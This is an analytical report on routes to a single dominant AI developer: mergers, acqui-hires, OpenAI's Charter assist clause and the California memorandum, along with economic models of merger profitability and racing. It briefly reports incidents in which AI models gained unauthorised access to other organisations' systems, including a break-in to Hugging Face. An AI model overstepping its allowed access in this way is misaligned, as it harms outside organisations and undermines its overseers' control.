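# Mergers, acquisitions and assist clauses as routes to a single dominant AI developer

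## How separate AI developers can become one

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In December 2026, about a dozen companies fit that description, almost all of them American or Chinese. People who study how power could concentrate around AI ask whether that number could fall to one. By this they mean a unipolar outcome, in which one developer is so far ahead or so large that no other can check it.

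An AI developer could become dominant by improving its models so much faster than its rivals that their work no longer matters. It could also combine with its rivals, through promises to assist, share purchases, hiring or mergers, until no independent rival remains. Consolidation refers to this second route, in which the number of developers falls because they join together.

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, a Chinese-language account of that report by 龙, gives the details. Altman prefers an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Demis plan, which he named after the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, would in effect merge the main AI companies,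 or pool their output, in an institution like the particle physics laboratory CERN, which would supply new models to the participating countries. In the Eliezer plan, named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first developer to reach recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) uses the resulting economic power to take away all the others' compute, the chips and data centres they train on. Altman called that plan obviously bad and said he included it for completeness. These details come from unnamed people describing an internal talk, so the wording deserves some caution, but Altman evidently does discuss a merger of the laboratories with employees as an option.

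One developer can outpace the others only if its lead grows, and there is some reason to think it could. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes evidence that AI has dramatically sped up Anthropic's own AI development, and says some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. But it also describes similar, if less alarming, evidence from OpenAI, and if both companies speed up together, neither will necessarily pull ahead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, and the games ended with several winners. These results are weak evidence about the real world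 because they depend on the designers' rules, but a close finish is at least worth planning for.

When developers are closely matched, combination is the only one of the two routes still open, because it does not require anyone to be far ahead. Two followers can join and pass the leader, or the leader can absorb the one rival able to check it. Either way, the combined company gains in a single transaction researchers, chips and data that would take years to gather. A modest lead can also make a developer a more attractive partner, and a well-chosen partner can then greatly extend that lead.

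### From a promise to a full merger

The table lists the ways developers can combine, from loosest to tightest, and what typically passes from one side to the other in each. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

| Form | Staff | Model weights | Compute | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to assist | Keep their employer, but may work on the other project | Pass only if the parties agree to share them | Can be lent | Does not pass |
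| Minority stake | Stay | Stay | Often flows from investor to developer | Passes in part, if the shares carry votes or vetoes |
| Acqui-hire | Founders and key researchers move | Originals stay; a licence may cover a copy | Usually stays | Does not formally pass |
| Acquisition | Pass, except those who leave | Pass | Passes, subject to supply contracts | Passes to the buyer |
| Full merger | Form one workforce | Pooled | Pooled | One board and one management |

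An agreement to assist may be a contract or only a public promise. One version is the assist clause, in which a developer commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it once that project is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No assets change hands when the developer makes the commitment, but if the condition is met, the market loses a competitor without a sale.

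An investor that buys a minority stake in a developer gives it money in return for a claim on its profits and, in some cases, votes. Google holds such a stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract capped the stake at 15%. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts it at 13.4% after Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and reports that it carries no vote on general matters. Even without votes, an investor can make a developer less independent, for example through the terms on which it supplies the developer.

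In an acqui-hire, the buyer recruits a company's founders and leading researchers and often pays the company for a licence to its technology. The company survives with its name and shareholders, so the number of developers formally stays the same. But the company may well no longer be able to train a model near the frontier, because a few hundred people hold much of the field's know-how.

An acquisition transfers everything a developer has, including control over its decisions, but it can leave the number of independent developers unchanged. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that xAI accounted for $250 billion of the $1.25 trillion. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the purchase as a transaction between entities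 under common control, because Elon Musk already controlled both, so the deal did not eliminate a rival. An acqui-hire between two real competitors, even a much smaller one, would do more to reduce the number of independent developers.

In a full merger, unlike a cash purchase, the two sides must agree on how many shares in the combined company each side's owners receive and who runs it. SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, which also share a chief executive, Musk, are negotiating these points. *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (Parekh, 2026) describes two committees, with five directors in total, working on an all-share deal while Musk officially takes no part in the talks. The companies had not settled terms by early December, according to *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (EconoTimes, 2026), and any deal would need the support of more than half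 of Tesla's outstanding shares.

The table is ordered by degree of control, but compute supply does not follow that order. In an announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts of Google's AI chips through Google and Broadcom, and access to processors in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres. Google and SpaceX both train models that compete with Anthropic's, so two direct rivals supply it with the industry's most expensive input, though neither elects its directors.

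### The developers and who controls them

Observers do not agree on how many frontier developers there are. For the United States, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three "frontier champions", and 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a survey by a Chinese technology outlet from August 2026, counts four: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Meta, which also trains large general-purpose models, makes a fifth on a generous reading. The American list in December 2026 is then:

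- OpenAI: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- Anthropic: a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.
- Google: its parent Alphabet is a public company in which the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes between them, through shares with ten votes each.
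- SpaceX, which owns xAI: Elon Musk, with roughly 82% of the votes on the figures in the June share-sale filing.
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, who holds a majority of the votes.

China has more names and a less stable cast. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, describes developers there building ever larger models to narrow the gap with their American rivals. Six stand out:

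- DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng founded it and his hedge fund High-Flyer financed it; Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as backers of its latest round.
- Alibaba: a public company in which a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board.
- ByteDance: a private company, with its founder Zhang Yiming as the central shareholder.
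- Moonshot AI: Yang Zhilin, one of the founders whom CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiles.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai: co-founder Tang Jie and his associates; the shares trade in Hong Kong.
- MiniMax: founder Yan Junjie; its shares trade in Hong Kong as well.

For the Chinese start-ups, a founder's name indicates who leads the company but does not prove that the founder holds a voting majority. New developers can also join the list. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that three large companies from other parts of the technology industry had begun developing their own language models, and likened them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Such new entrants work against consolidation, at least as long as they can get close to the frontier.

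Developers can combine only if the people who control them agree, and at the leading American companies that is a small group. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the arrangement in the most detail. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so a merger would ordinarily need the approval of its board and then its stockholders. The trust's directors are a majority of the board, and the founders' single special share outvotes all the ordinary shares combined. A merger would therefore need the support of both the trust's directors and the founders.

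The Foundation's board has the final say at OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the restructuring of October 2025, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, but the Foundation alone chooses the company's directors. It would keep that power even if it sold its whole stake, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. At SpaceX, Musk can decide any shareholder vote by himself.

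### Measuring how close a market is to one developer

A bare count of companies treats a giant and a start-up alike. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which weights each company by its size. To compute it, take every company's market share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopolist has a market share of 100 percent, so the index reaches its maximum of 10,000. Competition authorities use thresholds on this scale when they review mergers.

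In an invented market, six developers, A to F, have shares of 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5%. The squares of these shares are 900, 625, 400, 100, 100 and 25, which add up to an HHI of 2,150. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of developers, which is the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same concentration. Here it is 10,000 / 2,150, or about 4.65.

When two companies with market shares a and b merge and keep their customers, the HHI rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. If B and C merge, the index rises by 2 × 25 × 20 = 1,000, from 2,150 to 3,150, and the effective number drops to 3.17. The new company has 45% of the market and overtakes A, which has 30% and was larger than either B or C before the merger.

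If A and B merge instead, the HHI rises by 1,500 to 3,650 and the effective number falls to 2.74. If A reaches the same 55% share by outpacing the other five, whose shares shrink in proportion, the HHI is about 3,540 and the effective number is 2.82, so the index hardly distinguishes the two routes. But the merger leaves five independent developers, while outpacing leaves six, one of which might catch up. An HHI for AI should therefore be reported with a count of independent developers.

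It also requires deciding what the shares measure. Revenue is the easiest figure to find, and it makes the market look very concentrated. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) compares that $11 billion with $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The two American companies take just over 90% of the revenue of these eight, which exclude Google, SpaceX and Meta. Even if those two split their revenue equally, and the five Chinese companies behind ByteDance split theirs equally, the effective number is only about 2.4. But revenue undercounts developers that publish their weights for others to run. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, outside services handled about 75% of the traffic to Zhipu's GLM-5 over one day in September, so Zhipu has more influence on the market than its income suggests.

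Shares of compute would give another answer, but it is hard to decide which company to credit. SpaceX owns the processors in Colossus that Anthropic rents, so they count towards SpaceX's share by ownership and Anthropic's by use. Counting by ownership would give the hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft) large shares, and a developer that rents everything would hardly appear. Shares by use are a better guide to who can train the next model, and shares by ownership to who could cut off the supply.

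Capability is the measure most relevant to a unipolar outcome, but it is the hardest to express as shares. Test scores do not add up to 100%, and two laboratories that merge do not get a model twice as good. A developer a few months behind may score nearly as well as the leader on most tests, which would make the field look like eight or ten near-equals. But if AI is speeding up AI research, those few months could be the only difference that matters.

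## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist another project

OpenAI's assist clause depends on how close a developer is to AGI, which is hard to measure. The clause is in the Charter, which OpenAI published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), a year before it set up a commercial subsidiary.

### The wording

OpenAI fears that the last stretch of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" nears AGI "before we do", OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It expects to settle the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

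A "project" could be a government programme or an international consortium as well as a company, and OpenAI sets no condition about nationality. It does not define "value-aligned" either. The term most naturally means that the project shares OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but that standard hardly distinguishes one laboratory from another. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found them remarkably similar. "Safety-conscious" should distinguish developers better, because a developer's conduct can contradict its mission statement. But OpenAI does not specify what evidence would count, such as outside testing or a record of incidents.

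A project would reach the example's even odds over two years with a constant 29.3% chance of success each year, because 1 − 0.707² = 0.5. OpenAI might therefore have to step aside for a project that will probably still not have AGI a year later. Stepping aside this early makes sense if the aim is to prevent a race before its last stage, but it means relying on a forecast. Several projects could also pass the threshold at once, since their separate chances need not add up to 100%, and OpenAI does not explain which of them it would assist.

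"Before we do" could mean that the rival must come close to building AGI while OpenAI is still some way off, or only that the rival must be more likely to build it first. If the two developers stay equally close, the clause never applies under the first reading, and under the second it depends on a guess about which will finish a few weeks or months sooner.

OpenAI promises to stop competing only with "this project", so it could keep competing with other developers. That would be difficult in practice, since a model that draws customers from Google would also draw them from Anthropic. The promise could mean that OpenAI would stop training models meant to reach AGI but keep selling ChatGPT, or that it would close product lines as well. Assistance could mean safety research, staff, compute, money or model weights, and OpenAI sets no minimum.

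OpenAI's own board and management would decide whether the other project is good enough, whether it is close enough to building AGI and what counts as stopping, with no outside judge. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation could overrule them by replacing the company's directors, but the two boards have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by campaigners, found in October 2026 that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The only point OpenAI cannot settle alone is the terms of assistance, which the other project would have to agree to.

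### A rival announces that it is close

Suppose that in December 2026 Anthropic announced a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2028. Those odds would exceed the ones in OpenAI's example, but OpenAI would have to believe them. The Charter gives it no access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and companies have a reason to sound confident, since confidence can attract investors and staff. If OpenAI's researchers put the chance at 40%, nobody has the authority to decide which estimate applies.

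OpenAI's view of its own progress would matter as much. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and campaigners that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Managers who believe this can say that Anthropic is not ahead, in which case the clause does not apply on either reading of "before we do". Leading developers tend to be confident about their own prospects, so the condition that another project is ahead is probably the easiest for OpenAI to deny.

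Anthropic would have a good claim to be value-aligned. Its certificate of incorporation, which Lévesque quotes, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its safety record is more open to dispute. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after running by accident in environments without proper isolation. The coalition considers OpenAI's own incident, in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, arguably the most serious of these, so OpenAI could hardly disqualify Anthropic over such incidents without disqualifying itself.

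Even if OpenAI accepted that Anthropic met every condition, assisting it would use OpenAI's own resources. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. During such a shortage, any chips it lent to Anthropic would come out of the capacity its customers were using. Anthropic might also decline the offer, for instance because it did not want a competitor's staff near its model weights.

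OpenAI could therefore decline at several steps without clearly breaking its promise. Declining would be much harder if outside testers had confirmed the rival's lead, OpenAI's own scientists accepted that they were a year or more behind, and the rival had a clean safety record. The clause's meaning is fairly definite in that situation, which is also the one closest to a single dominant developer. OpenAI's help would then extend the rival's already long lead.

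### The 2026 principles

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, listed five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention stopping for another project or assisting one. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, treated it as a new version of the 2018 document and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

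That conclusion goes too far. Altman did not write that the principles replace the Charter or that OpenAI withdraws anything in it, and he promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. On 16 August 2026, OpenAI's website still had the Charter with the clause intact. Not For Private Gain also found it there when it reviewed OpenAI's conduct in September.

The assist clause is separate from a clause in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft that made news at the same time. Under the Microsoft clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison recorded the apparent end of that clause on 27 April, a day after Altman published his principles. The clause concerned a licence, and its end does not affect OpenAI's promise to help a rival.

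Still, OpenAI seems to have moved away from the idea. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. The closest they come to the assist clause is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Developers collaborating in this way could all pause and then resume competing. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult to reach.

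On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, and they proposed shared safety standards. In 2018, OpenAI had treated competition near AGI mainly as a danger. It now values competition as a safeguard, which gives it a reason to want several developers at the frontier, although Altman was still discussing a merger of the laboratories with his staff in October.

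### What the California memorandum requires

OpenAI could have dropped the promise quietly when it restructured. Its first proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the Charter, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, then negotiated changes. An attorney in the Delaware office described the Charter as "one of the key concessions that we got". In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta listed the priority of safety among the things his office had secured.

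A memorandum of 27 October 2025 between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires the commercial company to publish the Charter. Paragraph 4, which contains this requirement, describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI would breach the memorandum if it took the Charter down, and the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear the dispute.

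It is much less clear whether OpenAI must also act on what it publishes. A lawyer for the state could argue that a company has to follow the principles it "will use". OpenAI could answer that the paragraph obliges it only to publish the document, and that the rest describes what the document contains. Not For Private Gain, which welcomed the concession, thinks the clause would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. Even if a court sided with the state, it would have to enforce a promise that gives only an example of what would trigger it.

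Paragraph 4 also does not clearly fix the Charter's wording. It refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI puts there later. No paragraph expressly requires OpenAI to warn the Attorney General before it edits the text. Paragraph 19 covers some changes to "the PBC Delaware charter", but that is the company's certificate of incorporation, a different document.

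The memorandum has more force if assistance turns into a sale or merger. Paragraph 7 requires the company to get the nonprofit's written approval before it agrees to sell material assets or enters a "deemed liquidation event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales of the whole company. Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. The table applies both paragraphs to steps OpenAI might take.

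| Step by the company | Nonprofit's written approval (paragraph 7) | 21 days' notice to the Attorney General (paragraph 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Lending staff or compute to a rival | Probably unnecessary | Probably unnecessary |
| Selling part of its technology | Necessary if the assets are material | Necessary only if control changes |
| Merging into a rival that takes control | Necessary | Necessary |
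| Changing its legal mission | Necessary | Necessary |
| Editing the OpenAI Charter | Not listed | Not listed |
| Issuing Class B shares to buy a rival | Exempt from the rule on new voting shares | Not listed |

The notice period gives the California Attorney General time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and the notice does not count as filed until it contains all the material facts. It does not give him a veto, so he would probably have to go to court to stop a deal he objected to.

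These paragraphs protect the nonprofit's control of OpenAI but do little to stop OpenAI from absorbing other developers. Paragraph 7 makes an exception for Class B shares the company issues in connection with an acquisition. OpenAI could also stop competing and lend its researchers to a rival without telling the Attorney General in advance. His office would presumably learn of it at one of the regular meetings paragraph 18 provides for.

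Paragraph 17 requires the company to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first report whether it still stands by the assist clause and what it has done to prepare to carry it out. OpenAI had not published a report by then. No report had been found by early December, over a month after the restructuring's first anniversary on 28 October, although OpenAI may have released one with little notice. OpenAI is not known to have answered the coalition publicly.

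### Whether the promise would slow a race

The argument for the clause is that it removes the leading developer's reason to hurry. If two developers are a few months apart and both want to spend half a year testing their next model, the leader may be overtaken while it tests. It therefore cuts its tests short, and the follower does the same to keep up. If the follower has promised to stop competing, the leader can finish its tests, and the follower's researchers can work on the leader's safety problems. Since only a safety-conscious project qualifies for help, the promise also gives every developer some reason to be careful.

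Making such a promise early helps, because a developer that does not yet know whether it will lead gives up less by promising than one that can already see it is behind. The clause also fits the rest of the Charter, in which OpenAI says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain concludes from this that the mission might, in some circumstances, require OpenAI not to compete.

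All of this depends on the leader believing that the follower will stop, which is hard to believe when the trigger is so vague. A defender of the clause can fairly reply that a precise test written in 2018 would be outdated by now. OpenAI left the details to agreements, and it could now negotiate one that names outside evaluators, sets a threshold and specifies the help. But more than eight years after OpenAI published the Charter, no such agreement is public, so a rival planning its safety tests has little to rely on.

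Another problem is that OpenAI would judge its own case. The best evidence that someone inside might decide against the company's commercial interest comes from the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested delays. He had met no pushback, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain. But delaying a product is a far smaller sacrifice than ceasing to compete. The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

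Investors would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped competing. Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, end up favouring financial interest in such conflicts. Not For Private Gain explains that OpenAI's shareholders can put some pressure on the board, since a two-thirds vote lets them remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. The nonprofit also has money at stake. Its shares were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, and it will receive more if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this reward could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

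Paragraph 8 of the memorandum partly answers this. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI placed the assist clause under the Charter's heading on long-term safety, so there is a good argument that a decision to stop competing and assist another project is a safety issue. However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what "safety and security" covers.

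The mission also gives directors less guidance than it once did. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured. Directors would still have legal grounds to honour the clause against investors' wishes, but those who did not want to could argue that OpenAI would serve the mission better by building AGI itself.

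Another weakness is that OpenAI seems to be the only frontier developer that has promised to stop competing and assist a rival, although a private understanding could exist. The mission statements of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Lévesque quotes concern the AI those companies build themselves. OpenAI's promise can therefore reassure the leading developer only when OpenAI is behind. If OpenAI leads, it has no promise from its rivals that would let it slow down safely.

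OpenAI's promise would also do less to slow a race with many rivals. If only two developers were competing, OpenAI's withdrawal would leave the leader with no competitor. With about a dozen frontier developers, the leader would still have reason to hurry, because Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese companies would still be competing with it. A one-sided promise becomes more useful as the number of developers falls, but that is also when keeping it would contribute most to leaving a single developer.

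The assist clause conflicts with OpenAI's commitment elsewhere in the Charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", because assistance would add OpenAI's researchers and chips to a developer that was already ahead. The conflict would remain even if competition law allowed the assistance. Someone who thinks a rushed race is the greater danger can accept that concentration of power, particularly if the leader submits to outside oversight in return. OpenAI could ask for such conditions in a case-by-case agreement. But if the conditions gave OpenAI a lasting say in how the other project develops and uses its AI, the two developers would in effect have merged.

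## Economic models of merging and staying out

Under the assist clause, OpenAI would give up its own chance of building AGI in order to improve safety. Economists, by contrast, have mostly studied firms that merge only when it raises their profits. In several of their models, two firms lose money by merging, and a firm that stays out while its rivals merge gains the most.

### Merging when firms compete on quantity

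Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983) that a merger can reduce the merging firms' joint profit. They used the Cournot model, in which firms sell identical products, each firm decides how much to produce, and total output determines the price.

In the simplest version, the price falls by one unit for each extra unit sold, and all firms have the same constant cost per unit. Let M be the highest price any customer would pay minus that cost. With n firms, each produces M/(n + 1) and earns M²/(n + 1)². The profits below are in units of M².

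Three firms each earn a profit of 1/16. If two of them merge, two sellers remain and each earns 1/9. The merging pair's joint profit falls from 2/16 (0.125) to 1/9 (0.111). The merged firm raises the price by producing less than the pair did, but the third firm responds by producing more. The third firm, which stayed out of the merger, earns 78% more.

A merger of all three firms raises total profit from 3/16 to 1/4, because no outsider is left to expand. In general, merging pays in this model only when nearly every firm joins. With five equal firms, a merger of four just breaks even. With twelve, roughly the number of frontier developers today, at least ten have to join for a merger to pay. Such an industry would not shrink to one firm through a series of individually profitable mergers.

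### The reward for staying out

Even a merger of all three firms can fail. An equal split of the monopoly profit of 1/4 gives each owner 1/12, but a firm that stays out while the other two merge earns 1/9. If all three owners insist on 1/9, their claims add up to 1/3, which is more than the monopoly profit.

Refusing to merge pays for the third firm only if the other two merge without it, which would lower their own profits. If they would call off the deal instead, the third firm still earns 1/16 and would do better to accept 1/12. Holding out works best when the other firms have already merged.

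Suppose firm A buys its two rivals one after the other. It has to pay the first seller at least 1/16 and the second at least 1/9, which the second could earn as the only remaining rival. A keeps 0.076, slightly more than the 0.063 it earned before. Each rival wants to sell last because the second seller gets more, but if both demand 1/9, A keeps only 0.028 and has no reason to start buying.

*The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) models acquisition as a game in which owners bid for rival firms and set asking prices for their own. Under simplifying assumptions, it finds that acquisitions can produce a monopoly only in industries with relatively few firms. Partial monopolization was either limited in scope or could be prevented by barring any owner from acquiring more than half of the firms.

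In the earlier approach, the firms' owners have only one chance to trade. *Mergers under Entry*, a later economics paper, extends the approach to a dynamic game in which one merger may lead to others, so a merger that loses money at first can still be worthwhile. In the three-firm example, two firms that merge lose 1/72 between them, but they can then combine with the third firm for a further gain of 1/36. If the merged firm gets half of that gain, it exactly recovers the loss.

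### A contest for one prize

If the first developer to build AGI takes most of the value, the race resembles a contest more than an ordinary product market. In the standard model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant decides how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Losers do not get their money back. For a prize worth 1, each of n contestants spends (n − 1)/n² and expects a net gain of 1/n².

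| Independent firms | Profit of each when competing on quantity | Expected payoff of each in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/25 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

When two of three contestants merge, their joint payoff rises from 2/9 to 1/4 of the prize, but when two of four merge, it falls from 2/16 to 1/9. The results differ because the first merger cuts total spending by a sixth of the prize and the second cuts it by only a twelfth.

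Holding out is also less of an obstacle. The last outsider expects 1/4 of the prize, so if three owners each demand that much, a quarter is left over. Four owners' demands would use up the whole prize, and five owners' would exceed it. Three contestants could therefore agree to combine completely, whereas in the quantity model only two firms could.

These results depend on how strongly spending affects the outcome. *Merger in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2000) found that the profitability of a merger depends on this and on the number of contestants. Raising each contestant's spending to the power 1.2 before calculating the shares makes the contest more decisive. Two of four contestants then gain by merging, as their combined payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.067. *Merger and Collusion in Contests*, by the same economists, considered whether firms that cooperate should enter fewer products.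 A merged AI developer would similarly have to decide whether to continue both research programmes or put everything into one.

### Which model fits frontier AI

The contest model is the better guide to a merger close to AGI, when the prize could be far larger than current sales. Whether merging is worthwhile then depends on how many developers have a real chance of winning. If all dozen do, merging in pairs brings no gain. If only three do, any two of them gain by combining, and all three could agree on a full merger.

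The quantity model fits the sale of AI services while compute is scarce, because a developer short of chips cannot easily expand to take a rival's customers. But prices have at times been too low for either model to describe the market well. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the leading developers barely covered their variable costs, and compared this with Bertrand competition, in which firms selling identical products undercut one another until no profit remains. Under Bertrand competition, two of three firms neither gain nor lose by merging, and an outsider earns nothing by holding out. All the firms can then easily agree to merge, because none of them can make a profit any other way.

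In all these models, the merged firm is no better at its work than either of the firms that formed it. But AI developers that merge can pool chips, data and research results. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, includes such a gain. If two developers are worth 100 each and cooperation makes their assets 20% more productive, they gain 40 between them. He weighs this gain against the cost of finding assets that fit together, agreeing on rights to the results and checking that the other side keeps its word. He assumes this cost is high enough to make direct cooperation unprofitable. But his formal condition only requires the cost to exceed some fraction of the gain, so a cost of 30 against a gain of 40 could meet the condition and still leave the deal profitable.

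Mistrust can prevent a merger even when both sides would profit from it. Before signing, each side has to reveal enough about its unreleased models for the other to value them, and if the talks fail, a competitor has that information. The founders and trustees who control the leading developers also care about more than profit. Anthropic reportedly declined a merger with OpenAI in 2023, and an owner who objects to who would run the combined company may refuse to sell at any price.

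### Training costs and natural monopoly

Training costs weaken the case against merging more than anything else does. Suppose each of the three firms in the quantity model must pay a fixed cost to train its model, and a merged firm trains only one. Two firms then gain by merging if the training cost exceeds 1/72, about 22% of what each firm earned before training costs. If the training cost exceeds two-thirds of those earnings, the holdout problem also disappears, because an outsider has to pay for its own training.

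Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the costs of the most capable models push their market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. Training is expensive, but answering one more request costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check documents, which spreads the training cost over many markets. They noted that a single producer would be efficient in terms of production alone, since several developers training large models for the same tasks duplicate the expense. They also warned that a single producer would have substantial market power.

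A newcomer has to pay for training before it has any customers, and it needs chips, data and researchers that established developers have already secured. Vipra and Korinek expected very few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it. A natural monopoly can arise without a merger if the weaker developers run out of money. But a developer that cannot afford its next model has good reason to sell before it runs out.

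The market soon became more competitive than Korinek and Vipra had described. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, according to their revised paper, 16 developers had produced better models than the original GPT-4, and several had published the weights for anyone to run. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. In blind comparisons, users preferred the best model to the second-best only about 55% of the time.

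Developers that caught up with GPT-4 more than a year after its release showed that followers can reach an old frontier. The small gaps between the leading models are stronger evidence, because they concern the frontier at the time. Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might become concentrated later, since spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year. At that rate, spending grows 243-fold in five years, which fewer companies could afford. So far, rising costs have not reduced the field to a handful of developers.

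Buying out the field is also less attractive when new competitors can enter cheaply. If all three firms in the quantity model merge and one competitor then enters, the merged firm earns 1/9, less than the 3/16 the three firms earned in total before the merger. In the contest, the merged firm's payoff is 1/4, down from a combined 1/3. Open-weight models have a similar effect even when they are less capable, because they limit what a monopolist can charge for ordinary tasks. These deterrents are weaker in a race to AGI, where the merged developer might win before a newcomer catches up.

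### The number of developers and the risk of catastrophe

A merger that profits the firms' owners may harm everyone else, or benefit them too if it makes the race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's safety level. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than risk-taking. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0 if they do not mind who succeeds to 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

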